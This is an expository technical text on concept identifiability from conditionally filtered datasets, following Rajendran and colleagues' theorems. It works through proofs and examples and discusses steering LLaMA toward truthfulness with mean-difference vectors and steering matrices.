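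Straight directions are still not rare. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) found them alongside curved surfaces and separate clusters in the same kind of analysis. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that earlier work found flat representations of continents, US states and colours, and one-dimensional curves for months, historical years and sentence length. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts with many values, tests both flat subspaces and curved manifolds, but applies its curved methods only to ordered concepts, because it is not obvious how to fit a curve through an unordered category such as animals. The linear assumption is most plausible for contrasts with two values, such as French and English. Any two points lie on a line, so the open question is whether that line has the same direction in every text.

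## Identifying concepts from diverse contexts

Even if a concept corresponds to one straight direction in some space behind the data, that direction is hard to recover when an analyst sees only a nonlinear distortion of the space, because nonlinear ICA on a single dataset has infinitely many solutions. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), the final version of *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues prove that a handful of datasets, each selected for different concepts, makes the problem solvable. The number of datasets depends on how many concepts the analyst wants, not on the size of the hidden space, which may be far larger.

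### Atoms, valuations and filtered datasets

Rajendran and colleagues write each observation as $X = f(Z)$, where $Z$ is an unobserved, or latent, vector of $d_z$ numbers. They require $f$ to be differentiable and injective, so two different latent vectors never produce the same observation, but $f$ can otherwise be arbitrarily nonlinear. The entries of $Z$ need not be the true causes of the data or mean anything to a person, as long as the concepts of interest are linear functions of $Z$.

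A concept is then a linear map $A$ from $\mathbb{R}^{d_z}$ to $\mathbb{R}^{d_C}$, and a valuation is a vector $b$ of $d_C$ target values. An observation $x$ satisfies the concept with valuation $b$ if $A f^{-1}(x) = b$. This $A$ maps latent vectors to concept values, the opposite direction from the matrix in $z = Ac$.

An atom is a one-dimensional concept with a single reading direction $a$ and value $\langle a, z\rangle$. If redness and size are atoms, "small dark red object" is a two-dimensional concept, where $A$ has one row for redness, with a high target value, and one row for size, with a low target value.

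To define a dataset about a concept, imagine someone collecting photographs of red objects. The collector starts with a pool of photographs of objects of every colour, judges how red each one is, and keeps those whose judged redness equals a target $b$. The judgement is noisy: it equals $\tilde b = \langle a, z\rangle + \epsilon$, where the error $\epsilon$ is independent of $z$ and has a symmetric density $q$. If $p$ is the distribution of latent vectors in the pool, Bayes' rule gives their distribution in the red collection:

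$$p(z \mid \tilde b = b) \;\propto\; p(\tilde b = b \mid z)\,p(z) = q(b - \langle a, z\rangle)\,p(z) .$$

A collector who filters on several atoms at once makes an independent error about each, so the densities multiply:

$$p_C(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{k=1}^{d_C} q\big((Az - b)_k\big) .$$

This is the concept conditional distribution. For the theorems, $q$ is a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.

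The valuation is the value the collector aims for, which usually differs from the average of the collection. If redness in the pool is standard Gaussian and the collector aims for 2 with $\sigma^2 = 1$, multiplying the two densities gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2. Photographs with a redness of 2 are rare in the pool, so many of the ones the collector keeps are less red than they looked.

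The pool's distribution $p$ is completely unrestricted, and in particular the concepts may be correlated in it. If red objects in the pool tend to be small, the red collection will contain small objects too, and subtracting the pool's mean from the collection's mean would mix redness with size, as it mixed French with formality. The ratio of the two densities does not have this problem. Taking logarithms gives

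$$\ln p(z) - \ln p_C(z) = \frac{(\langle a, z\rangle - b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant} .$$

The pool's distribution has cancelled, along with every correlation in it, and only the atom that the collector filtered on remains.

The cancellation depends on how one defines the filtered data. Rajendran and colleagues describe two other definitions in an appendix. In one, redness in the collection follows a prescribed distribution exactly, and objects of any given redness have the same distribution of other properties as they do in the pool. In the other, redness is independent of the other properties, which keep their overall distribution. This roughly corresponds to an intervention. Under both definitions, the log ratio retains part of $p$. Rajendran and colleagues chose the filtering definition because it is closest to how people collect data.

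### Two matrices and two conditions

Now fix $n$ linearly independent atoms $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Besides the unfiltered pool, which serves as the base dataset, the analyst has $m$ filtered datasets from the same pool. Each is an environment, and $S_e$ is the set of atoms on which the collector of environment $e$ filtered. Two matrices with $m$ rows and $n$ columns summarise the collection. The environment-concept matrix $M$ records which atoms each collector used, and the environment-valuation matrix $B$ records the targets:

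$$M_{ei} = \begin{cases} 1/\sigma^2 & \text{if } i \in S_e\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad B_{ei} = \begin{cases} b_i^e/\sigma^2 & \text{if } i \in S_e\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $b_i^e$ is the valuation of atom $i$ in environment $e$. Rajendran and colleagues impose two diversity conditions on the environments.

- The rank of $M$ is $n$, and some vector $v$ with $m$ entries satisfies $v^\top M = 0$ while leaving no zero entry in $v^\top B$.
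- For every ordered pair of different atoms $i$ and $j$, some environment filters on $i$ but not on $j$.

The rank requirement means that the choices of atoms vary enough between environments. The vector $v$ weights the environments so that these choices cancel out but each atom's valuations do not. The other condition requires that, for any two atoms, some environment includes the first without the second. This does not follow from the requirements on rank and $v$. For example, filters on $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ can satisfy both, although atom 2 never appears without atom 1.

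A matrix of rank $n$ can have a nonzero $v$ with $v^\top M = 0$ only if it has at least $n+1$ rows, so the analyst needs at least $n+2$ datasets, counting the base. Rajendran and colleagues also show that $n+2$ are typically enough. If every $n$ rows of $M$ are linearly independent and the valuations are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the first condition holds with probability 1. Filtering once on each atom alone and once on all of them together works for any number of atoms.

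### What the theorem recovers

Their main result, Theorem 1, assumes that $f$ is injective and differentiable, that the atoms are linearly independent and each appears in some environment, that the filters are Gaussian with a shared variance, and that both diversity conditions hold. Take any other model that generates the same base and filtered datasets, with its own latent space, function $\tilde f$, base distribution, atoms $\tilde a_i$ and valuations. Let $u_i(x)$ be the value of atom $a_i$ for observation $x$ in the first model, and $\tilde u_i(x)$ the value of $\tilde a_i$ in the other. Then there are a permutation $\pi$, nonzero numbers $\lambda_i$ and a vector $w$ such that, for every $x$,

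$$\tilde u_{\pi(i)}(x) = \lambda_i\, u_i(x) + \lambda_i\,\langle a_i, w\rangle .$$

This is permutation-scaling identifiability with a constant added, so two analysts who fit the same data can differ about redness only in their unit and zero point. The valuations transform in the same way, $\tilde b_i = \lambda_i(b_i + \langle a_i, w\rangle)$. (The paper's definition of identifiability has a minus sign here, but the algebra gives a plus, as does the last line of its first proof.)

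The data determine how many atoms there are and which environments filter on which atoms, so the analyst doesn't have to know either in advance. However, the analyst can't tell from the data alone which concept each atom represents. For example, an analyst may learn that environments 2 and 5 filter on the same atom, but needs the collectors' instructions to know that the atom is redness.

Everything outside the span of the atoms remains undetermined, including most of $f$. The angles between atoms are also undetermined, because they still depend on the choice of latent coordinates. A steering vector that raises redness by one unit and leaves the values of the other atoms unchanged has to satisfy $n$ linear equations. Its remaining $d_z - n$ degrees of freedom could change concepts that no collector filtered on.

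### Two atoms and four datasets

The smallest interesting case has two atoms, which could be redness and size. Let $\sigma^2 = 1$, and suppose that one collector filters on redness, a second on size and a third on both. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} b_1 & 0\\ 0 & b_2\\ b_1' & b_2'\end{pmatrix},$$

where primes mark the valuations of the third collector. The rank of $M$ is 2. Up to a multiple, the only vector with $v^\top M = 0$ is $v = (1, 1, -1)$, which gives

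$$v^\top B = (b_1 - b_1',\; b_2 - b_2') .$$

The first diversity condition therefore holds exactly when the third collector aims for a different redness than the first and a different size than the second. The other condition also holds, because each atom has its own environment. Including the base dataset, this example uses four datasets for two atoms.

A second collection for redness alone could not replace the joint environment. The rows of $M$ would be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so $v$ would be $(1,0,-1)$, and the size entry of $v^\top B$ would be zero whatever the valuations. The joint environment provides a second valuation for both atoms, so fewer environments are needed.

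The conditions fail more seriously if every collector filters on both atoms. All rows of $M$ are then $(1,1)$, so its rank is 1. Rajendran and colleagues motivate the pairwise condition with an agent that sees only objects that are both red and large, and that has no way to separate the two concepts. The algebra shows that varied targets do not help either. Write $u = (\langle a_1, z\rangle, \langle a_2, z\rangle)$ for the two atom values. The filter in environment $e$ multiplies the base density by a constant times

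$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|u - b^e\|^2\right) ,$$

which depends only on the distance between $u$ and the target $b^e$. Rotating $u$ and all the targets by 45 degrees preserves every such distance. A model with the atoms $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(a_2-a_1)/\sqrt2$ therefore generates exactly the same datasets, even if the collectors have gathered large pale objects, small dark red ones and a thousand other combinations. This is the rotation that made two independent Gaussian concepts unidentifiable, and here it survives with any base distribution.

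### A proof with 2n + 1 datasets

Rajendran and colleagues first prove a simpler result, Theorem 2, which needs more datasets. The proof adapts the argument for identifiable variational autoencoders (iVAE), generative networks that Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Theorem 2 assumes that the number of atoms is known and that the $m \times 2n$ matrix $(M, B)$, formed by placing $M$ and $B$ side by side, has rank $2n$.

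Suppose that two models fit all the datasets. The function $\varphi = \tilde f^{-1}\circ f$ takes the latent vector of an observation in the first model to its latent vector in the second. Changing variables in the density of environment $e$ gives

$$p^e(z) = \left|\det J_\varphi(z)\right|\,\tilde p^e(\varphi(z)) ,$$

where $J_\varphi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\varphi$. The base density satisfies the same equation with the same determinant, because all datasets share one $f$. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the determinant, and with it the only place where the unknown nonlinearity entered:

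$$\ln p(z) - \ln p^e(z) = \ln \tilde p(\varphi(z)) - \ln \tilde p^e(\varphi(z)) .$$

Both sides are quadratic functions of the atoms. Let $u$ now contain the $n$ true atom values, $\tilde u$ the $n$ learned ones, and $u^{(2)}$ and $\tilde u^{(2)}$ their squares. Putting the $m$ equations together gives

$$\tfrac12 M u^{(2)} - B u = \tfrac12 \tilde M \tilde u^{(2)} - \tilde B \tilde u + k ,$$

with $k$ a vector of constants.

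The rank assumption allows us to solve these equations for one quantity at a time. For each atom $i$ there is a vector $r$ with $r^\top M = 0$ and $r^\top B = -e_i^\top$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $r^\top$ leaves only $u_i$ on the left:

$$u_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha_j \tilde u_j^2 + \beta_j \tilde u_j\right) + \gamma .$$

There is also a vector $s$ with $s^\top M = 2e_i^\top$ and $s^\top B = 0$, and multiplying by $s^\top$ isolates the square:

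$$u_i^2 = \sum_j \left(\eta_j \tilde u_j^2 + \theta_j \tilde u_j\right) + \kappa .$$

The square of the first expression must equal the second. If some $\alpha_j$ were nonzero, squaring would produce a term $\alpha_j^2\tilde u_j^4$, but the second expression has no fourth powers. The learned atoms are linearly independent and can vary freely, so no other term could cancel this one. So every $\alpha_j$ must be zero, and $u_i = \sum_j \beta_j\tilde u_j + \gamma$.

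Squaring this sum produces cross terms $2\beta_j\beta_k\tilde u_j\tilde u_k$. The second expression has no cross terms either, so at most one $\beta_j$ is nonzero. Since $u_i$ isn't constant, exactly one is. Each true atom is therefore a multiple of one learned atom plus a constant. Two true atoms cannot share a learned atom because they vary independently, so the pairing is one-to-one, which completes the proof.

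A rank of $2n$ requires at least $2n$ filtered datasets, or $2n+1$ counting the base dataset. The simplest design filters on each atom alone at two different valuations. Each atom requires two because the logarithm of a Gaussian density contains both the value and its square, which are separate unknowns in this proof.

### From 2n + 1 to n + 2

When $n$ exceeds 1, $n+1$ filtered datasets give too few equations to isolate every value and every square. But the squares are determined by the values, and the atoms that each environment filters on affect the geometry of the data. The proof of Theorem 1 uses both facts, first recovering $M$ and $B$ and then comparing the two models.

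The starting point is again the difference of log densities, this time as a function of the observation:

$$G_e(x) = \ln p_X(x) - \ln p_X^e(x) .$$

With unlimited data, an analyst can compute $G_e$ without knowing anything about the latent space. As a function of the latent variables, $G_e$ is quadratic in each atom that environment $e$ filters on and constant in all other directions. The observations that minimize $G_e$ therefore form a surface of dimension $d_z - |S_e|$. For a sum of several $G_e$, the dimension is $d_z$ minus the number of atoms that at least one of those environments filters on.

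In the example of redness and size, suppose $d_z = 10$. The three surfaces have dimensions 9, 9 and 8. Adding the first two functions gives a surface of dimension 8, so these environments filter on different atoms. Adding the first and third also gives 8, so the first environment's atom is one of the third's. Rajendran and colleagues show by induction that such dimensions always determine $M$ up to the order of the atoms.

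The valuations come next, and here the proof uses the pairwise condition. To study atom $i$, take all the environments that do not filter on it. By the pairwise condition, these together filter on every other atom, so restricting attention to the lowest points of their summed $G_e$ holds the other atoms fixed and leaves $i$ free. If two environments $e$ and $e'$ do filter on $i$, each of their functions is now a parabola in $u_i$ with its lowest point at that environment's valuation. At the lowest point of $G_e$, the value of $G_{e'}$ exceeds its own minimum by

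$$\tfrac12\left(b_i^e - b_i^{e'}\right)^2$$

when $\sigma^2 = 1$. The data therefore reveal the distances between the valuations of each atom, which determine the valuations up to a shift and a change of sign.

After matching the order, signs and scales, the two models share the same $M$ and $B$, and it remains to show that their atom values agree. Take redness and size with solo valuations $b_1 = b_2 = 2$ and joint valuations $(1, 3)$. The first two environments determine $(u_1 - 2)^2$ and $(u_2 - 2)^2$, so each learned value is either the true one or its mirror image on the other side of 2. For a photograph with true values $(3, 5)$, the candidates are $(3,5)$, $(1,5)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The combination $v = (1,1,-1)$ removes the squares and leaves

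$$g_1 + g_2 - g_3 = (b_1' - b_1)u_1 + (b_2' - b_2)u_2 + \text{constant} = -u_1 + u_2 + \text{constant} ,$$

where $g_e$ is $G_e$ written in terms of the atoms. Apart from the constant, the four candidates give 2, 4, −4 and −2, so only the true pair fits. On the line $u_1 = u_2$ the double mirror image fits as well, but the learned values are a continuous function of the true ones, and the points around the line settle the matter.

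If the third collector had also aimed for a redness of 2, redness would have dropped out of this combination, and the data would have shown only how far each photograph's redness was from 2. Mirroring the redness of every photograph around 2 would be harmless, because the theorem allows a negative $\lambda_i$ and a shift. A learned coordinate would be a problem if it mirrored only some of them. When the latent vectors fill the whole space in both models, continuity and invertibility rule this out, so in such a small case the condition on $v$ is stronger than necessary. Rajendran and colleagues expect that $n+1$ datasets could suffice under suitable assumptions, but think a proof would probably need more advanced algebra.

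For $n$ atoms, the proof differentiates the equations and obtains

$$M\,\mathrm{diag}(u) - B = \left(M\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde u) - B\right) D ,$$

where $D$ contains the derivatives of the learned values with respect to the true ones. Multiplying both sides by the pseudoinverse of $M$ and by $v^\top$ reduces them to $n+1$ rows and $n$ columns. A matrix with more rows than columns has a nonzero vector $w$ that gives zero when multiplied from the left. For almost every $u$, the matrix $D$ is invertible, so the same $w$ must also give zero with $\tilde u$ in place of $u$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $w_i(u_i - \tilde u_i) = 0$ for each atom. The requirement that $v^\top B$ have no zero entries guarantees that every $w_i$ is nonzero for almost every $u$, so the learned and true values agree there and, by continuity, everywhere.

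### Seven datasets or a thousand

Rajendran and colleagues compare their result with methods that recover the whole latent vector. In their example, there are 1,000 latent dimensions and the analyst cares about five concepts. Methods from causal representation learning typically need at least one intervention per latent variable. The iVAE approach needs one dataset for each statistic of each latent variable's distribution (a Gaussian has two), plus one more dataset.

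| What the analyst recovers | Datasets | With $n = 5$, $d_z = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole latent vector, by interventions | at least about $d_z$ | about 1,000 |
| Whole latent vector, by iVAE with Gaussians | $2d_z + 1$ | 2,001 |
| $n$ atoms, Theorem 2 | $2n + 1$ | 11 |
| $n$ atoms, Theorem 1 | $n + 2$ | 7 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the more modest goal, since even the simpler theorem requires only 11 datasets. The harder proof reduces that to seven. Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge that some other methods also avoid the dependence on $d_z$ by assuming the data has a certain structure.

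These figures are numbers of datasets, not examples, and estimating the ratio of two densities from samples gets harder as the observations get larger. In practice, one can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell filtered from unfiltered examples. Rajendran and colleagues did this to test the theory on synthetic data with known concepts.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Injectivity means that each observation determines the value of every atom exactly. A white ball in red light can look the same as a red ball in white light, and a photograph of either then has two possible latent vectors. The problem is more basic for text because sentences are discrete, so a continuous range of latent vectors cannot map injectively to them, and $X$ has no density to compare. The theory fits language models better if $X$ is the activation instead of the text.

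For activations, however, the problem may be much easier than the one the theorem solves. If the activation $z$ is itself linear in the concepts, the analyst observes the latent space up to a linear map, and the second derivative of the log ratio is

$$\nabla_z^2\left[\ln p(z) - \ln p^e(z)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S_e} a_i a_i^\top .$$

When a collector filters on a single atom, this matrix has rank one and gives $a_i$ directly, up to sign and scale. One filtered dataset per atom plus the base dataset, $n+1$ in total, would be enough without a joint environment. The extra machinery of Theorem 1 is useful when the map from concepts to observations is nonlinear and unknown. The theorem motivates the framework's application to language models more than it justifies it, because Rajendran and colleagues assume there that large-scale training has already removed the nonlinearity.

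Linear independence is a mild requirement because it applies only to the atoms of interest. The model may represent thousands of other concepts in overlapping directions without affecting the result. It is harder to know whether a human concept is an atom. Rajendran and colleagues use redness as an example of an atom, but note in an appendix that representing a colour typically takes at least two numbers. The weekday circle is a similar case, because selecting texts about any one day fixes both of its coordinates and so violates the pairwise condition.

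The proof relies on the filter being Gaussian, although this is described as a conventional modelling choice. After filtering on one atom, the log ratio is a function of that atom's value. The analyst knows that this function is a parabola with a fixed width, so its height shows how far each observation lies from the target. If the function's shape were unknown, one filtered dataset would identify the value only up to a distortion, as in the nonlinear ICA results that use environments. Real filters often have a different shape. For example, someone who labels answers as true or false probably keeps everything above a threshold, in which case the log ratio flattens out for clearly true answers instead of rising again. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other noise distributions, with different proofs, but prove only the Gaussian case.

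They also require each atom's filter to have the same variance in every environment, though the variance may differ between atoms. Theorem 2 does not require this, so using fewer datasets means collecting them more uniformly. The proof of Theorem 1 recovers which atoms each filter uses but takes their weights in $M$ as given. Those weights are wrong if the collector of the joint dataset judges redness more carelessly than the collector of the red dataset. The product form of the filter also requires errors about different atoms to be independent, which fails if a collector tends to overrate the redness of large objects.

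All filtered datasets must also come from the same pool as the base, since otherwise $p$ does not cancel. Steering datasets often violate this assumption. If the French texts come from newspapers and the pool from web forums, the log ratio includes every difference between newspapers and forums, such as formality. Selecting French texts from a mixed pool would satisfy the assumption even if they were more formal than the rest of the pool.

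Conditional data are much easier to obtain than interventional data. Hospitals that admit patients by severity of illness and websites that label their images both produce filtered datasets without anyone designing an experiment. Rajendran and colleagues point out that interventions are impossible for some concepts, such as psychological traits. By relying on conditional data, they give up causal claims and do not treat concepts as variables connected by a causal graph. For example, a collection of red objects shows what other properties red objects have, which can differ from what would change if someone painted an object red.

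## From identified concepts to steering a language model

Theorem 1 guarantees that the data determine the concepts, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding them. Rajendran and colleagues provide a procedure and test it on synthetic data. For language models, they use a simpler method based on averages of activation differences, which the theorem does not cover.

### One classifier per environment

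Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of examples from a filtered dataset and from the base dataset, and learns to tell them apart as well as anything could. Its log-odds for an observation $x$ are then $\ln p^e(x) - \ln p(x)$, the difference of log densities on which the proofs rely. With $u_i$ for the value of atom $i$, this difference is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\tfrac12 M_{ei}\,u_i^2 + B_{ei}\,u_i\right) + c_e ,$$

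where $M$ and $B$ are the environment-concept and environment-valuation matrices and $c_e$ is a constant. Rajendran and colleagues give the classifier for environment $e$ a last layer of the same form:

$$g_e(x) = \alpha_e - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta_{ek}\,h_k(x)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma_{ek}\,h_k(x) .$$

All the classifiers share a single neural network, the encoder, whose outputs are the functions $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Only the numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differ between environments. Training minimises the total classification loss plus a small penalty on the absolute values of the $\beta$s. The penalty favours solutions where each environment filters on few atoms.

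At the optimum, each $h_k$ should equal one atom's value up to scale and shift. The last layer then also gives the collectors' targets, because $\gamma_{ek}/(2\beta_{ek})$ is the valuation in the units of $h_k$. An ordinary classifier could separate the datasets equally well, but we would have no reason to expect its hidden units to correspond to the atoms. The network doesn't match Theorem 1 exactly, because the theorem assumes that each atom's filter has the same variance in every environment, while the network can have a different $\beta$ in each one.

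For the synthetic tests, the researchers drew latent vectors from a random mixture of three Gaussians and turned them into observations with either a linear map or a small neural network. They used $n+1$ filtered datasets of 5,000 examples each. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| Concepts, latent dimension, observed dimension | $R^2$ (linear map) | MCC (linear map) | $R^2$ (network) | MCC (network) |
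|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4, 8, 10 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4, 15, 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4, 20, 22 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4, 25, 28 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In the three smaller settings $R^2$ is at least 0.94, so the encoder has captured nearly all the information about the concepts. The theorem also guarantees that each concept is recovered separately, and an MCC of 0.87 falls short of that. Rotating two independent concepts by 30 degrees would produce the same score and give a steering vector of $0.87\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$. The true separation may be worse than the scores indicate, because the researchers chose the concept vectors at random, which generally makes the concept values correlated and can therefore inflate MCC.

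Scores also tend to fall as the latent dimension grows from 8 to 25, even though the number of concepts and datasets stays the same, so with finite samples the scores depend on more than the number of datasets.

Filtering can also require many samples. Rajendran and colleagues generate filtered data by rejection sampling, in which they draw a latent vector and keep it with probability proportional to the filter's density at that vector. For a standard Gaussian concept, a filter centered on the mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps about 10% of the draws. A joint filter on five such independent concepts keeps about one draw in 100,000. A design with one dataset for each atom and one for all of them together therefore needs few datasets, but it may need an enormous pool of samples to filter.

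The researchers also looked for signs of the theory in CLIP, a family of models trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Images captioned "a red flower" resemble a dataset filtered on two atoms. The researchers used two CLIP models with different architectures to embed computer-generated scenes with six known properties, such as the shape and size of an object. For each property, they fitted logistic regressions to distinguish pairs of values and averaged the resulting directions. Held-out images clustered by shape along the shape direction. In one model, the average positions of cubes and ellipsoids along this direction were 8.2 and −11.8, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 3.1 respectively.

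If both models had identified the same atoms, their values for a property would have a correlation of 1 or −1. The measured correlations were 0.95 for shape, 0.83 to 0.86 for three kinds of hue, −0.70 for orientation and 0.53 for scale. The figure for scale is hard to reconcile with the average values reported for each scale, which fall steadily in both models and imply a correlation of at least 0.8. The experiment used labels to select all these directions, so it supports the linearity assumption more than it supports identification from contexts. Rajendran and colleagues add that CLIP's training objective does not directly match their theory.

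### Averaging true and false answers

With language models, the researchers assume that pretraining on diverse text has already learned the nonlinearity up to a linear map, so they train no encoder and only need to find the right direction in the activations. Their test case is truthfulness, and they start from a technique that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed in *Inference-Time Intervention* for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two models derived from it.

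Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false reference answers. They ran each question-answer pair through the model, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate on held-out examples, while many did no better than chance. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their preferred setting) and added $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each selected head at every step of generation, where $\theta$ is the head's "truthful" direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

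For $\theta$ they compared the weights of the probe with the mean difference between activations for true and false answers. The mean difference worked best, and Rajendran and colleagues offer an explanation. Let $\eta_i$ be the activation for a true answer to question $i$ minus the activation for a false one. If $r$ is the reading direction for truthfulness and its values for false and true statements are $b_0$ and $b_1$, then

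$$r^\top \eta_i = b_1 - b_0$$

for every pair, so the average $\eta$ of all the $\eta_i$ also changes truthfulness by $b_1 - b_0$. A good steering vector also needs $s^\top\eta = 0$ for the reading direction $s$ of any other concept that matters. This holds if the two answers in each pair never differ in that concept. It holds approximately if they do differ, but the differences are random, independent and centred on zero. If such accidental changes have a standard deviation of 1, a single pair makes a poor steering vector, but the average of 400 pairs has an error of only about 0.05.

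The mean difference isolates the intended concept only if the accidental changes are centred. In TruthfulQA they may not be, because the reference answer to some questions is "I have no comment". If true answers are more evasive than false ones on average, the mean difference also contains evasiveness, just as the French vector contained formality. This would be consistent with the trade-off Li and colleagues observed between truthfulness and helpfulness as they increased $\alpha$. They counted "I have no comment" replies to measure how uninformative the model had become. Rajendran and colleagues instead interpret the trade-off as a sign that truthfulness and helpfulness are composite concepts that share some atoms. The trade-off alone isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

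The argument also assumes pairs, but Inference-Time Intervention subtracts the mean over all false answers from the mean over all true ones. The proportion of true answers varies between questions, so the difference partly reflects the topics of questions with mostly true answers.

### Reading directions and steering vectors

The mean difference estimates a steering vector. Theorem 1, on the other hand, identifies the values of concepts, which give reading directions. To see how the two differ, suppose that $z = Ac$ with an invertible matrix $A$. The steering vector $a_k$ for concept $k$ is a column of $A$, while its reading direction $r_k$ is a row of $A^{-1}$. If we change coordinates to $z' = Tz$, they become

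$$a_k' = T a_k, \qquad r_k' = T^{-\top} r_k .$$

Even if the two vectors are parallel in one coordinate system, they will generally not be parallel in another.

Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33\\ 0 & 1.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $(1, 0)$ to an activation raises concept 1 by one unit and leaves concept 2 unchanged. The reading direction for concept 1 is $(1, -1.33)$. The second entry is there to cancel the contribution of concept 2, whose column $(0.8, 0.6)$ points partly in the same direction. That makes it ideal for measuring concept 1 and bad for changing it: adding $(1, -1.33)$ to an activation changes the concepts by

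$$A^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1.33\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78\\ -2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

Even if we scale the vector down so that concept 1 rises by exactly one unit, concept 2 still falls by 0.8.

Rajendran and colleagues describe one natural choice of steering vector as the pseudoinverse of the matrix of reading directions, multiplied by $b_1 - b_0$. For a single atom, this is a multiple of the reading direction. They don't know that direction, so they approximate it with the mean difference. The approximation fails in the example. If the pairs differ by one unit in concept 1 and their changes in concept 2 cancel, the mean difference is $(1, 0)$, and collecting more pairs will not bring it closer to the reading direction, $(1, -1.33)$. The two would be parallel only if the steering vector for concept 1 were orthogonal to the steering vectors of all other concepts, and Rajendran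 and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. However, the mean difference is better for steering than the reading direction it fails to approximate, because it leaves concept 2 unchanged.

Knowing one reading direction leaves many candidate steering vectors. In the example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, -0.75)$ and $(0.36, -0.48)$ all raise concept 1 by one unit, but they change concept 2 by 0, −1.25 and −0.8 respectively. The pseudoinverse gives the last because it is the shortest, and which vector is shortest depends on the coordinates. Identifying concept 2 as well would be enough to choose among them in two dimensions, but not in an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

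Additional information about the activations can help with this choice. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is $\Sigma = AA^\top$, and so

$$\Sigma\, r_k = AA^\top r_k = a_k .$$

In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1.33\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the correct steering vector. The inner product of Park and colleagues makes the same kind of conversion at the last layer. If the concepts instead have a correlation of 0.4, the formula returns $a_1 + 0.4\,a_2$, and adding this vector moves both concepts.

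Li and colleagues compared two directions for steering LLaMA-7B. The weights of a probe that predicts truthfulness are roughly a reading direction. The mean difference, which is the average change from false to true, is roughly a steering vector. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the unmodified model got 30.5%. A random direction raised this to 31.2%, the probe weights to 34.8% and the mean difference to 42.3%. A larger gain from the mean difference than from the probe weights is expected if concepts are not orthogonal. However, the researchers tuned the strength separately for each direction, and at the chosen strengths the mean difference changed the model's predictions considerably more, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering.

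The same geometry casts doubt on the inference that truth occupies a subspace. Li and colleagues drew this conclusion after training a second probe on the best head, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, and finding that it still beat chance. Rajendran and colleagues restate it as truthfulness not being an atom. But in the two-dimensional example, concept 1 has a single reading direction by construction. Suppose it takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, while concept 2 is an independent standard Gaussian. A probe along $(1.33, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the reading direction, measures $1.33\,c_1 + 1.67\,c_2$ and classifies concept 1 correctly in about 66% of examples. Non-orthogonal concepts would therefore produce a second successful probe even if truthfulness were an atom.

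### Steering matrices

The idea that truthfulness might need several directions led Rajendran and colleagues to let the steering vector depend on the prompt. Any weighted average of the pair differences $\eta_i$ changes truthfulness by the right amount, provided that the weights add up to 1, so one can choose the weights to suit the prompt. They take a separate sentence-embedding model $\lambda$, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, and weight each pair by the similarity between the prompt $x$ and the false example $c_i^F$:

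$$\eta(x) = \sum_i \langle \lambda(x), \lambda(c_i^F)\rangle\,\eta_i = \Big(\sum_i \eta_i\,\lambda(c_i^F)^\top\Big)\lambda(x) .$$

The matrix in brackets is the steering matrix. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so an engineer computes it once. Each new prompt then needs only one embedding and one matrix multiplication. (The paper has the activation $h(x)$ in place of the last $\lambda(x)$, which does not follow from the preceding line.) In the experiments, the researchers embedded only the questions and rescaled $\eta(x)$ to a fixed length.

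The rationale is that similar prompts involve similar concepts. For a medical question, pairs about medicine are more likely to keep the medical concepts fixed than pairs about history or law. But unequal weights weaken the averaging. If 25 of the 400 pairs in the earlier calculation carry almost all the weight, the error from accidental changes rises from about 0.05 to 0.2. Weights can also be negative, in which case a pair pushes the model towards falsehood. Rajendran and colleagues argue that negative weights do no harm because the side effects remain random, but their argument doesn't address the effect on truthfulness.

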